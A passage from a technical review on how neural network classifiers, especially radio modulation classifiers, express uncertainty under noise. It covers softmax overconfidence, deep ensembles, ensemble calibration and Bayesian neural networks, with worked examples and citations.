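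Overconfidence still appears in recent experiments. In *Efficient Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing*, Denoodt and Oramas (2025) trained a convolutional network to recognise which of 20 devices had sent a radio signal. On clean test signals, the answers it gave with 80% to 90% confidence were right only about 65% of the time. Temperature scaling brought this network much closer to calibration, but on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, it made the predictions more confident and the calibration worse.

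Errors in the training labels can instead make confidence too low. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), classifiers trained without added label errors had an average confidence 6.6 percentage points above their accuracy. With random errors in 20% of the labels, confidence was 12.3 points below accuracy, and with errors in 40% it was 24.3 points below. Each noisy setting had only one run. Wrong labels train a network to give some probability to wrong classes, but they also affected the data used to set the temperature, and the experiment could not separate the two effects. Human experts make mistakes when they label heart or brain recordings, so a single network's confidence on these recordings could be too low as well as too high.

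Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and future inputs come from the same distribution, which for a receiver means the same mixture of noise levels. A single temperature may be correct on average over that mixture but wrong at some levels, as with the classifier frozen at 10 dB.

### Scores that only compare classes

Softmax measures how strongly a network favours one class over the others, rather than how well any class fits the signal. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give the top class a confidence of 98%. Logits of −5, −9 and −10 give the same confidence, even though they would show that no class fits if logits measured the evidence for each class.

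Denoodt and Oramas encountered this problem when they split speech recordings into short pieces and classified each piece separately. If the speaker is silent for half a second, all the logits may be negative, but softmax still produces a peak. When they averaged the probabilities, the silent piece counted as much as a piece with clear speech.

Evenly split probabilities are also ambiguous. A network might give BPSK and QPSK 50% each because the signal has features of both, or because it has features of neither. De Jong and colleagues describe a framework that calls conflicting evidence "dissonance" and missing evidence "vacuity", but softmax gives both the same score. If the signal used a third modulation that was not on the list, 50% each would still be misleading, because the probabilities of the listed modulations have to add up to one.

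Looking at the logits before softmax doesn't fully solve the problem. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so training does not determine their overall level. Large differences between the logits of the wrong classes also have little effect on the loss. In an example from Denoodt and Oramas, a network gives the correct class a logit of 17, and the loss is nearly zero whether the other three logits are close to 0 or all at −20. A negative logit is therefore a dependable sign of missing evidence only if the designer has trained the network to make it one.

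### Confidence far from the training data

A network can also become more confident as its input moves away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU). ReLU is a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

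A ReLU network is made of linear pieces. As long as the same units stay positive, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region the logits are

$$z_c(x) = v_c \cdot x + a_c$$

where the weights $v_c$ and the constant $a_c$ are fixed for that region. Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The line can cross each region only once, so after a last crossing it stays in one region forever. From there on, the difference between two logits is

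$$z_1(\alpha x) - z_2(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_1 - v_2) \cdot x + (a_1 - a_2)$$

The difference grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100%, unless $(v_1 - v_2) \cdot x$ is zero. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical weights in a region. The result also holds for networks with convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual pooling layers.

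Suppose that in the final region the logits are $0.3\alpha + 1$ for BPSK and $0.1\alpha + 2$ for QPSK. At $\alpha = 10$ the network chooses BPSK with 73% confidence, and at $\alpha = 50$ with 99.99%. A temperature of 10 would lower the confidence at $\alpha = 50$ to 71%, but under any fixed temperature the confidence still approaches 100% as $\alpha$ grows. With a temperature of 10, it would be above 99.99% again at $\alpha = 500$.

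The same argument applies to added noise. Write the received signal as $s + \sigma n$, where $s$ is the clean signal, $n$ is a fixed noise pattern and $\sigma$ is its strength. Increasing $\sigma$ also moves the input along a straight line, so the network's confidence eventually approaches 100%, and the predicted class depends mainly on the noise. The frozen classifier's logit of $20x$ is the simplest case.

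The network's architecture also contributes to high softmax scores. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, an older design, give nearly equal probabilities far from all their stored training examples, because their logits depend on the distance from those examples and shrink to zero as it grows. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network but adds an extra class, whose logit is a weighted sum of the squared features. When the features become very large, this logit grows faster than the others, and the extra class receives nearly all the probability.

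The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but image pixels have a maximum brightness, and many radio systems scale every window of samples to the same power. Hein and colleagues point out that their result doesn't directly apply to such bounded inputs, although they could still construct images that produced high confidence. They also proposed adding noise images to the training data and training the network to assign equal probabilities to all classes for those images. This reduced confidence on noise and on some unrelated pictures. For a receiver, the equivalent would be to include pure noise in the training data, so that it is no longer an unseen condition.

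### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards a constant, close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that best prediction is the class frequencies. The ideal posterior also approaches these frequencies when the noise is very strong.

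The study covered eight datasets of images and text, convolutional networks and transformers, and three loss functions. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily this classifier could tell them apart, the closer the network's predictions tended to be to the constant. The researchers calculated each input's distance to the constant before averaging, so confident but conflicting answers could not cancel out. In one example, a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures spread its probabilities more evenly across the classes as the researchers added noise to pictures of cars.

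Each layer of a network multiplies its features by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. In trained networks, these matrices respond mainly to a small set of patterns. Features from unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so they shrink as they pass through the layers, and the output depends increasingly on the biases. Kang and colleagues removed the signal at a late layer and found that the biases alone produced an output close to the class frequencies. They also proved, for a simplified type of ReLU network, that deep and wide networks tend to learn such a small set of patterns.

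Softmax confidence falls as the final features shrink. Suppose three classes have equal biases and a familiar signal produces logits of 8, 2 and 0, which give a confidence of 99.7%. If the features shrink to a quarter of their size, the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops to 74%. The confidence is 50% if the features shrink to a tenth of their size and 33% if they shrink to zero.

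Adversarial images, which an attacker alters to cause mistakes, were an exception. They produced larger features and moved predictions away from the constant. Impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, did the same in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. It raised the predicted ages, whereas blurring the photographs made the features smaller. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A radio classifier could make a similar mistake. If it has learned from clean signals that widely scattered points indicate a modulation with many points, noise that scatters the points may raise its score for that modulation.

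A drop in confidence is useful only if the system acts on it. Kang and colleagues gave a classifier one point for each right answer, took away four for each wrong one, and gave none for abstaining. A standard classifier almost never abstained, even on very unfamiliar inputs, because it chose the most probable class. A network trained to predict the reward for each action abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar. With ten equally common classes, guessing without looking at the image earns −3.5 points on average, so this network abstained by default.

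### When features grow and when they shrink

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, provide a formula that connects these opposite results. If the bias is negligible, the logit of class $c$ is

$$z_c = \lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos \theta_c$$

where $h$ is the list of final-layer features, $w_c$ holds the weights for the class, and $\theta_c$ is the angle between them. The size of the features, $\lVert h \rVert$, has the same effect as dividing by a temperature of $1 / \lVert h \rVert$. Doubling the features makes a prediction more confident, and halving them makes it less confident. The cosine measures how well the pattern of features matches the class.

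Hein and colleagues consider inputs that grow, which makes the features grow too. In most of the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the features shrank as the inputs became harder to recognise. One would therefore expect a network trained on fairly clean signals to produce smaller features in strong, unseen noise.

| Input | Size of the features | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raw samples, with amplitudes that grow with the noise | Grows | Approaches 100% |
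| Samples scaled to fixed power, where noise hides the learned patterns | Shrinks | Approaches the frequency of the most common class |
| Samples scaled to fixed power, where noise resembles the pattern of one class | May grow | May rise for that class |

Whether the argument of Hein and colleagues holds also depends on the network's normalisation layers. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each feature using averages calculated during training. These averages are fixed in use, so the layer is just another linear step and the argument still holds. Layer normalisation divides the features by their own spread on the current input. This largely cancels an increase in amplitude, so the argument no longer applies. Predictions can still drift towards a constant, however, because features of normal size may be a poor match for the next layer's weights. Kang and colleagues compared networks with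 no normalisation, batch normalisation and layer normalisation on rotated digits and noisy pictures, and the features behaved similarly in all of them.

The effect of noise inside a network also depends on its architecture. In *Signal to Noise Dynamics and Feature Robustness in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fiorentinos measured the signal-to-noise ratio at each layer as several networks processed brain scans. The ratio was closely related to accuracy in the VGG networks, which pass features straight from one layer to the next, but networks with connections that skip layers stayed accurate even as it declined. Although the thesis measured accuracy rather than confidence, its results are another reason to test each design instead of inferring its behaviour from another network's.

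### Confidence measured against noise

Denoodt and Oramas tested networks on radio signals, speech and pictures with increasing amounts of noise, and measured the entropy of the predictions. At low noise levels, entropy rose as accuracy fell, so the networks were becoming less certain. At higher levels, the networks became overconfident in wrong answers, both with and without temperature scaling. The frozen classifier's confidence also falls slightly before rising again. Larger inputs may be part of the reason in both cases, but the entropy curves alone are not enough to confirm this.

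The results varied with the task and the type of noise. In the speech experiment, where the network identified which of 251 speakers was talking, entropy rose and then levelled off under speckle noise. The results for noisy CIFAR-10 pictures also differ from those of Kang and colleagues, whose network became less confident. The two studies used different networks and noise settings, so neither result can be assumed to hold for convolutional networks in general.

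Denoodt and Oramas found a better sign that an answer is a guess by comparing predictions from different parts of the same input. Their method measures how much the logits vary between parts and uses a higher temperature when the variation is large. On the radio signals, the variation increased steadily with noise, and the entropy of the adjusted predictions rose as accuracy fell. On speech, the variation dipped at first under Gaussian noise, and they couldn't explain why. The method failed on geometrically transformed images because the parts gave similar predictions even when the network was wrong.

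### Why softmax often works better than expected

Softmax scores are often good at detecting unfamiliar pictures. Researchers usually measure this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scores would give 50%. Pearce and colleagues report values between 75% and 99% for ordinary softmax scores, and improvements of only 1 to 5 percentage points from methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty.

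They give two reasons. First, training tends to space the weight vectors of the classes evenly, which leaves a large region of low confidence between them. To test whether this spacing matters, they fixed the final weights in different arrangements and trained the rest of the network on three types of handwritten digit. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but only the networks with evenly spaced or freely trained weights were good at detecting pictures of clothing.

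Second, a deep network acts as a filter for the patterns that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar input rarely contains those patterns in the usual combination, so its features tend to be smaller or less like those of any class. Pearce and colleagues combined the two effects in a simplified formula. With $K$ evenly spaced classes and weights of length 1,

$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1) \exp\left[-\lVert h \rVert \left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)\right]}$$

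where $\theta$ is the angle between the features and the weights of the best-matching class. For three classes, features of size 3 that match a class perfectly give a confidence of 98%. If their size falls to 1, the confidence is 69%. If the match also weakens to a cosine of 0.5, it is 58%.

To test how well this filter works, the researchers trained a network on tiny black-and-white digits and then gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns that produced the highest confidence all had some features of digits. An example whose input is a single number has no such patterns to filter, and the most obvious way to make the input unfamiliar is to increase that number. Pearce and colleagues argue that such simple examples exaggerate the weakness of softmax. The frozen classifier is one of them, so it shows that a network can be overconfident but not that every network will be.

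When softmax scores fail to detect an unfamiliar picture, it is often because of feature overlap, meaning that the network gives familiar and unfamiliar pictures nearly the same final features. No score calculated from those features can then tell the pictures apart. Pearce and colleagues compared softmax with a method that estimates how common each combination of features was in training. From the difference, they attributed an average loss of 4.2 percentage points in detection score to the way softmax uses the features and 7.4 points to overlap. These estimates depend on how well the comparison method models the training features. Networks pretrained on a large image collection largely avoided both problems, with an average detection score of 99.5%.

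These results do not establish that the probabilities are calibrated, and detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting mistakes. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a network that screened photographs of the retina could improve its results by referring uncertain cases to a doctor. Results improved when cases were chosen using Monte Carlo dropout, which compares predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, but not consistently when they were chosen using the ordinary softmax output. De Jong and colleagues took a more favourable view of softmax nearly a decade later, but their findings do not guarantee that it will work on a particular task.

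Noisy signals are also harder than the pictures that Pearce and colleagues used. Those pictures had little aleatoric uncertainty, so almost every familiar one received high confidence, and a low score was a sign of something unfamiliar. A receiver trained on signals from −10 to 20 dB learns to give low confidence to many familiar signals too. It might give 40% to a BPSK signal at −10 dB and the same to a clear signal whose modulation was not in the training data. The first score may be exactly right, while the second comes from a gap in the training data, and the softmax probabilities of one network can't distinguish the two cases.

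## What does disagreement within an ensemble measure when the input is noisy?

An ensemble provides a measure of disagreement between its members as well as a confidence. Disagreement can distinguish a familiar modulation in heavy noise from an unknown one in a clear signal only if the members agree about the noisy signal and disagree about the clear one.

### How to build a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, give a short recipe:

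1. Choose one network design and make several copies, five by default, each with different random starting weights.
2. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, in its own random order, using a proper scoring rule such as the negative log-likelihood (NLL) as the loss.
3. Give each new signal to all the copies and average their softmax probabilities.

Older ensemble methods often use bagging, which trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training data. A sample as large as the original dataset contains about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, and that random initial weights and shuffling the training data produced enough variety without it.

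*Towards Reliable Transient Stability Prediction of Power Systems* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to sensor recordings from simulated power grids. Its convolutional networks differ only in their random initialisation, and predict whether the generators will stay synchronised after a fault. When their average confidence is low, the case is rejected and a slower simulation assesses it instead. With about 10% of cases rejected, the ensemble correctly classified all of the remaining unstable cases and at least 99% of the remaining stable ones.

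Ensemble members differ because many sets of weights fit the training data well, and a network's random initial weights influence which set it reaches. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that networks with different initial weights made distinctly different predictions, while networks saved at different points of a single training run made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart.

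Averaging the members' predictions helps only where they differ. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the ensemble improves on its members' average Brier score by exactly the variance between their predictions. Suppose two networks give BPSK probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the signal is BPSK. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41. The averaged prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25, an improvement of 0.16, which equals the variance between 0.9 and 0.1.

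The improvement levels off as the ensemble grows. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. The NLL fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and then 0.79. Five networks therefore gave almost 90% of the improvement that ten gave. Some engineers use larger ensembles, such as the one with 15 networks in *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification*.

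Five networks need five times the computation and memory of one. Training and running them in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation or storage, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out. *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Thuy and Benoit, 2024) compares less demanding designs on synthetic images of industrial parts, which a classifier may have to process at the speed of a conveyor belt. In a batch ensemble, the members share one matrix of weights per layer, and each member rescales it with two short lists of numbers. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five separate networks store five million weights, while a batch ensemble of five stores 1.01 million. The batch ensemble matched the deep ensemble of separate networks in accuracy and uncertainty.

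### Every member receives the same noise

Let $p_m(x)$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to BPSK for the received signal $x$, and let $\bar p(x)$ be the average over the $M$ members. The variance between members is

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \bigl( p_m(x) - \bar p(x) \bigr)^2$$

The same $x$, with the same noise, appears in every term, so only the learned rules $p_m$ vary. If all the members had learned the same rule, $D(x)$ would be zero however strong the noise was. Denoodt and Oramas compared a network's predictions for different parts of one input, which came closer to measuring the noise itself because each part contains different noise.

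With ample training data at a given noise level, minimising the NLL pushes every member towards the same probabilities, those given by Bayes' rule. In the example where a sender transmits +1 or −1, suppose three networks have trained at a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 dB. The correct logit is $0.2x$, and the networks have learned $0.18x$, $0.20x$ and $0.22x$. For $x = 0.5$ they give +1 probabilities of 52.2%, 52.5% and 52.7%. The predictive entropy is 0.69 nats, almost the maximum for two classes, but the mutual information is only about 0.00001 nats. The high entropy is correct because the input barely favours either class, and the low mutual information is correct because the members give almost the same probabilities.

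A user who looked only at the disagreement would conclude that this answer is reliable, although it has a 47% chance of being wrong. At noise levels seen in training, the entropy or confidence of the averaged prediction shows this risk.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

The averaged prediction can also fail at unseen noise levels. Suppose three networks trained only at 10 dB, where the correct logit is $20x$, have learned slopes of 16, 20 and 24. The sender now transmits +1 at −10 dB, and the receiver gets $x = -2$. At this noise level, about 17% of transmissions of +1 arrive at −2 or below.

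| Slope | Logit for $x = -2$ | Answer | Probability given to the true class, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −32 | −1 | about $10^{-14}$ |
| 20 | −40 | −1 | about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| 24 | −48 | −1 | about $10^{-21}$ |

All three networks predict the wrong class with near certainty, so predictive entropy and disagreement are both practically zero. A classifier with the correct slope of 0.2 would also predict −1, but with only 60% confidence.

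These networks disagree noticeably only when $x$ is close to zero. At $x = 0.1$, their confidence ranges from 83% to 92%. At −10 dB, half as many signals fall near zero as at 0 dB, so the average disagreement is about half as large, but the error rate rises from 16% to 38%.

Disagreement can also rise at noise levels not seen in training if the networks have learned to rely on different parts of the signal. Suppose the sender transmits each value twice, with independent noise, and the networks are again trained only at 10 dB. A network that uses only the first sample and one that uses only the second are each right 99.9% of the time at 10 dB. At −10 dB, each is right only 62% of the time, and they give opposite answers for 47% of signals.

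Averaging these two networks raises the accuracy at −10 dB to 67% and lowers the average confidence to about 76%, from 99% for either network alone. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 37 percentage points to 9. For 14% of signals, however, the noise reverses both samples, and the two networks agree on the wrong answer, usually with near certainty.

Real ensembles also agree on inputs they have never learned to classify. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, which concerns networks that replace engineering simulations, similarly warns that members that have learned very similar solutions have a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. An ensemble therefore has to be tested to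 see whether its members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

### Experiments with noisy labels and blurred images

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, measured how an ensemble's estimates changed as they made the data noisier. In one experiment they generated 6,000 training examples, each with two features and one of four classes, and randomly changed the labels of 1% to 75% of them. They used ensembles of ten small networks trained on bagged samples, unlike the members of a standard deep ensemble, and repeated each experiment three times.

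The aleatoric estimate, the mean entropy of the members' predictions, rose with the label noise. Wimmer and colleagues describe the epistemic estimate, the mutual information, as "ultra-low" at every noise level. Although noise in labels differs from noise in signals, both prevent the input from determining the label. If 75% of the labels are replaced at random, evenly across the four classes, an example keeps its original label about 44% of the time. Ten good networks should all learn this probability and therefore agree.

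They also trained deep ensembles of ten convolutional networks on pictures at reduced resolution. At 10% resolution, each picture has 3 × 3 pixels. The table shows the average estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the handwritten digits of MNIST and the colour pictures of CIFAR-10.

| Resolution | MNIST, aleatoric | MNIST, epistemic | CIFAR-10, aleatoric | CIFAR-10, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
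| 100% | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.048 | 0.068 |
| 50% | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.053 | 0.077 |
| 25% | 0.042 | 0.011 | 0.114 | 0.113 |
| 10% | 0.529 | 0.012 | 0.276 | 0.114 |
| 5% | 0.762 | 0.006 | 0.704 | 0.039 |

As image resolution fell, the epistemic estimate stayed close to zero on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it rose at first and then fell below its starting value, so the networks disagreed less at the lowest resolution than on sharp images.

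Wimmer and colleagues had expected epistemic uncertainty to rise somewhat, because noise makes the boundaries between classes harder to learn. They interpret the low mutual information as evidence that it is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. But these networks were trained on thousands of noisy examples, so low disagreement may have been correct. No one knows the true epistemic uncertainty in these experiments, so the results do not show which explanation is right.

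Their experiments with little training data are stronger evidence against the measure. With only 1% of the MNIST training set, about 600 pictures, the deep ensemble's epistemic estimate was 0.017, compared with 0.77 for a Bayesian method called the Laplace approximation. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's aleatoric estimate fell from 0.71 to 0.05 as the training set grew from 1% to 100%, although the pictures were no clearer. The aleatoric estimate had therefore included uncertainty that more data could remove.

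They also argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. A model that treats every probability of BPSK between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, a common way to represent knowing nothing, has only 28% of the maximum mutual information. The maximum occurs when half the members are certain of BPSK and the other half of QPSK.

### Averaging lowers confidence

An ensemble's averaged prediction is usually less confident than its members are on average, and never more confident. This helps when the members are overconfident, but makes the ensemble underconfident when they are already calibrated.

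For example, suppose the sender again transmits every value twice, and two perfectly calibrated networks, now trained at 0 dB, each use a different one of the two samples. If both samples equal 1, each network gives +1 a probability of 88%, and so does their average. The correct probability is 98%, because two independent samples are stronger evidence than one.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove a general result for two classes. Let $y$ be 1 for BPSK and 0 for QPSK, let $p$ be the predicted probability of BPSK, and define

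$$\text{DC} = \text{average of } \bigl[ (y - p)^2 - p(1 - p) \bigr]$$

This deviation from calibration (DC) is zero for a perfectly calibrated classifier, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. The ensemble's DC equals the average DC of its members minus twice the average variance between them. If every member has a DC of zero, the ensemble's DC is therefore negative unless the members are identical.

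The effect was large in their test on CIFAR-100:

| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.78 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of the temperature-scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.86 |
| Average of the original networks, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.77 |

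The first two rows help explain why earlier studies found that ensembles improve calibration. Those studies started with overconfident networks. Rahaman and Thiery recommend the procedure in the last row, which averages the predictions and then fits a single temperature on held-out data.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, explain the same problem in terms of accuracy. The temperature-scaled networks in the table were right 71% of the time and had a similar average confidence. Combining them raised accuracy to 78% but could not raise average confidence, so the ensemble had to be underconfident. Wu and Gales prove that, under certain conditions, an ensemble of calibrated members can be calibrated only if it is no more accurate than its members are on average. They too recommend calibrating the ensemble's prediction instead of each member's.

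Rahaman and Thiery also tested ensembles on pictures with added Gaussian noise, after training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.6% for single networks, 15.1% for the plain ensemble and 1.7% for the ensemble with a fitted temperature. This low ECE on unseen noise may not carry over to overconfident receivers, because the training used mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. The best temperature was below 1 in all their experiments, so it raised the ensemble's confidence. If the members become overconfident in unseen noise, as the three networks with slopes of 16, 20 and 24 do, raising their confidence makes the calibration error worse.

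Rising entropy doesn't guarantee calibration either. When Rahaman and Thiery sorted test images by their distance from the training set, the ensemble's entropy rose with distance, but its confidence fell more slowly than its accuracy.

### Could one larger network do the same?

Abe and colleagues asked whether disagreement provides any information about unfamiliar inputs that a single network lacks. The members of an ensemble disagree more on unfamiliar pictures, but each member is also less certain about them. The researchers therefore compared familiar and unfamiliar pictures on which the members had the same average uncertainty. If disagreement were a separate sign of unfamiliarity, it should still be higher for the unfamiliar pictures.

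Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagreed almost equally on familiar and unfamiliar pictures when the ensemble's confidence was the same. They tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, using new pictures from similar collections and artificially corrupted pictures. In every case the difference was at most a few percentage points or was not statistically significant. In a similar comparison, exact Bayesian inference produced higher variance on unfamiliar inputs, so Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble members are not true samples from a Bayesian posterior. If the result also holds for radio, disagreement may fail to separate a noisy BPSK signal from an unknown modulation when both have a confidence of 40%.

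They then compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network. Both had a Brier score (not divided by the number of classes) of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of similar pictures. Both also improved on a single small network for mostly the same pictures. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set.

Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a network, partly because training a single network that performs as well isn't always easy. They object to treating disagreement as a dependable measure of uncertainty under unfamiliar conditions. Their evidence comes from images, where most familiar inputs are clear, so it does not settle how disagreement behaves in a receiver trained on many noise levels.

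*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides a language model's epistemic loss into a visible part, which averaging an ensemble removes, and an invisible part, which remains because the members share the same errors. Both shrink as the models grow, but the visible part shrinks more slowly, so ensembles of larger models reveal a greater share of their epistemic uncertainty. For a fixed total number of parameters and a fixed amount of data, an ensemble also becomes competitive with one larger model at larger scales. Radio classifiers are usually far smaller than language models, so this result gives little reason to expect the same benefit for them.

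### Low disagreement without enough knowledge

Other recent work has found that ensemble members can agree when they should not. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks for data made up of connected points, such as road sensors. Networks trained from different random starts learned very similar functions and agreed even on shifted data, where their errors grew. Averaging them improved the NLL on that data by less than 3%. On one dataset, a different type of model reported much more epistemic uncertainty and achieved a better NLL, which suggests that the ensemble's low disagreement understated the epistemic uncertainty.

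*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that this problem is general and proves two results about extreme cases. One concerns ensembles of networks that have trained on many small problems and learned to predict from a few examples. Suppose every member has learned that, after a single BPSK signal, the next signal is BPSK with probability two thirds. Their disagreement is then zero, even though one signal leaves great uncertainty about how common BPSK is.

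The other result concerns networks that fit one fixed dataset perfectly, which is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble. Their disagreement comes from the random starting weights, and its size depends on how widely those weights are spread. For example, suppose one feature of the signal is always zero in the training data, at 10 dB. Its weight has no effect on the training loss, so without weight decay it keeps its random starting value. If noise at −10 dB makes the feature nonzero, the members disagree. Doubling the spread of the starting weights would double the differences between their logits, even though the training data would be unchanged.

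Most practical ensembles fall between these extremes. Their members may still disagree more on unfamiliar signals, but the amount of disagreement has no fixed meaning, so a threshold chosen for one ensemble may be wrong for another. Tomov and colleagues found that strong noise makes such estimates even less reliable.

### Which score to use

| Purpose | Score to use | What to check |
|---|---|---|
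| Withhold answers that are likely to be wrong | Confidence or entropy of the averaged prediction | Error rates among the accepted answers at each noise level |
| Estimate the chance that an answer is right | Averaged probabilities, after fitting one temperature | Whether the held-out signals have the same mixture of noise levels as the signals in use |
| Choose which signals to label for further training | Disagreement | Whether adding those signals improves accuracy more than adding random ones |
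| Detect unseen noise or an unknown modulation | Disagreement, together with the averaged confidence | Results on noise levels and modulations deliberately left out of training |

Chen and colleagues use the averaged confidence for the first purpose and choose a separate threshold for each of their two classes, because missing an unstable grid is worse than raising a false alarm. A receiver could also use a separate threshold for a modulation that is especially important to detect.

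To test whether disagreement reveals noise levels absent from training, an engineer could train an ensemble at signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 20 dB and test it at −5 and −10 dB. If disagreement stays low at 0 dB but rises at these lower ratios, it is a useful warning. If it stays low while errors increase, the networks are making the same mistakes, and adding more of the same kind is unlikely to help.

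## Do Bayesian neural networks become less certain as noise grows?

A deep ensemble averages a handful of trained networks, which may all have learned the same mistake. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) averages over every set of weights that is still plausible after training, including some that a few training runs would miss. At noise levels covered by the training data, its confidence falls, as a single network's does, because the plausible sets of weights all give spread-out probabilities to noisy signals. At unseen noise levels, averaging lowers confidence only if the plausible sets of weights disagree there. Whether they do depends on the training data, the designer's prior assumptions about the weights, and the method used to approximate the average.

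### Prior, posterior and average

The designer first chooses a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ before training. The usual choice is a normal distribution with mean zero for each weight. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the probability that each set of weights gives to the training labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$. The result is the posterior, where $D$ stands for the training data:

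$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(w) \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid x_n, w)}{\int p(w') \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid x_n, w') \, dw'}$$

To classify a new signal $x$, the BNN averages the predictions of all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability. In practice it averages over $S$ samples $w_1, \dots, w_S$ from the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w) \, p(w \mid D) \, dw \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

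Suppose a sender transmits +1 or −1, and the receiver considers two equally plausible rules for classifying a received signal $x$, one with logit $20x$ and the other with logit $2x$. The training data are ten signals with $x = 0.5$, all sent as +1. Each label has a probability of 99.995% under the first rule and 73% under the second, so after ten signals the first rule has a posterior probability of 96%. For a new signal with $x = 0.1$, the probability of +1 is 88% under the first rule and 55% under the second, and the average weighted by the rules' posterior probabilities is 87%.

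In Gaussian noise, the correct logit is $20x$ at 10 dB and $2x$ at 0 dB. If all the training signals arrive at 10 dB, the posterior weight on $2x$ shrinks as the data accumulate. This is right for 10 dB, but it removes the logit that the receiver would need at 0 dB. Gillis and Trappenberg write that with infinite data the posterior concentrates and epistemic uncertainty vanishes. But the uncertainty should not vanish for noise that the data never covered, however many clean signals there are.

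### What the approximations keep

Nobody can calculate the posterior of a realistic network exactly, because the integral runs over thousands or millions of weights. Engineers use several approximations.

Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions $q(w)$, often independent normal distributions, and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. Training maximises the evidence lower bound:

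$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\ln p(D \mid w)\bigr] - \text{KL}\bigl(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\bigr)$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. In *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty*, Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya (2022) use a normal distribution that also keeps some correlations between weights. They tested small networks on 20 tabular datasets and judged the BNN competitive with ordinary networks calibrated after training. Their test data came from the same datasets as the training data, so the result is evidence about performance on data similar to the training data.

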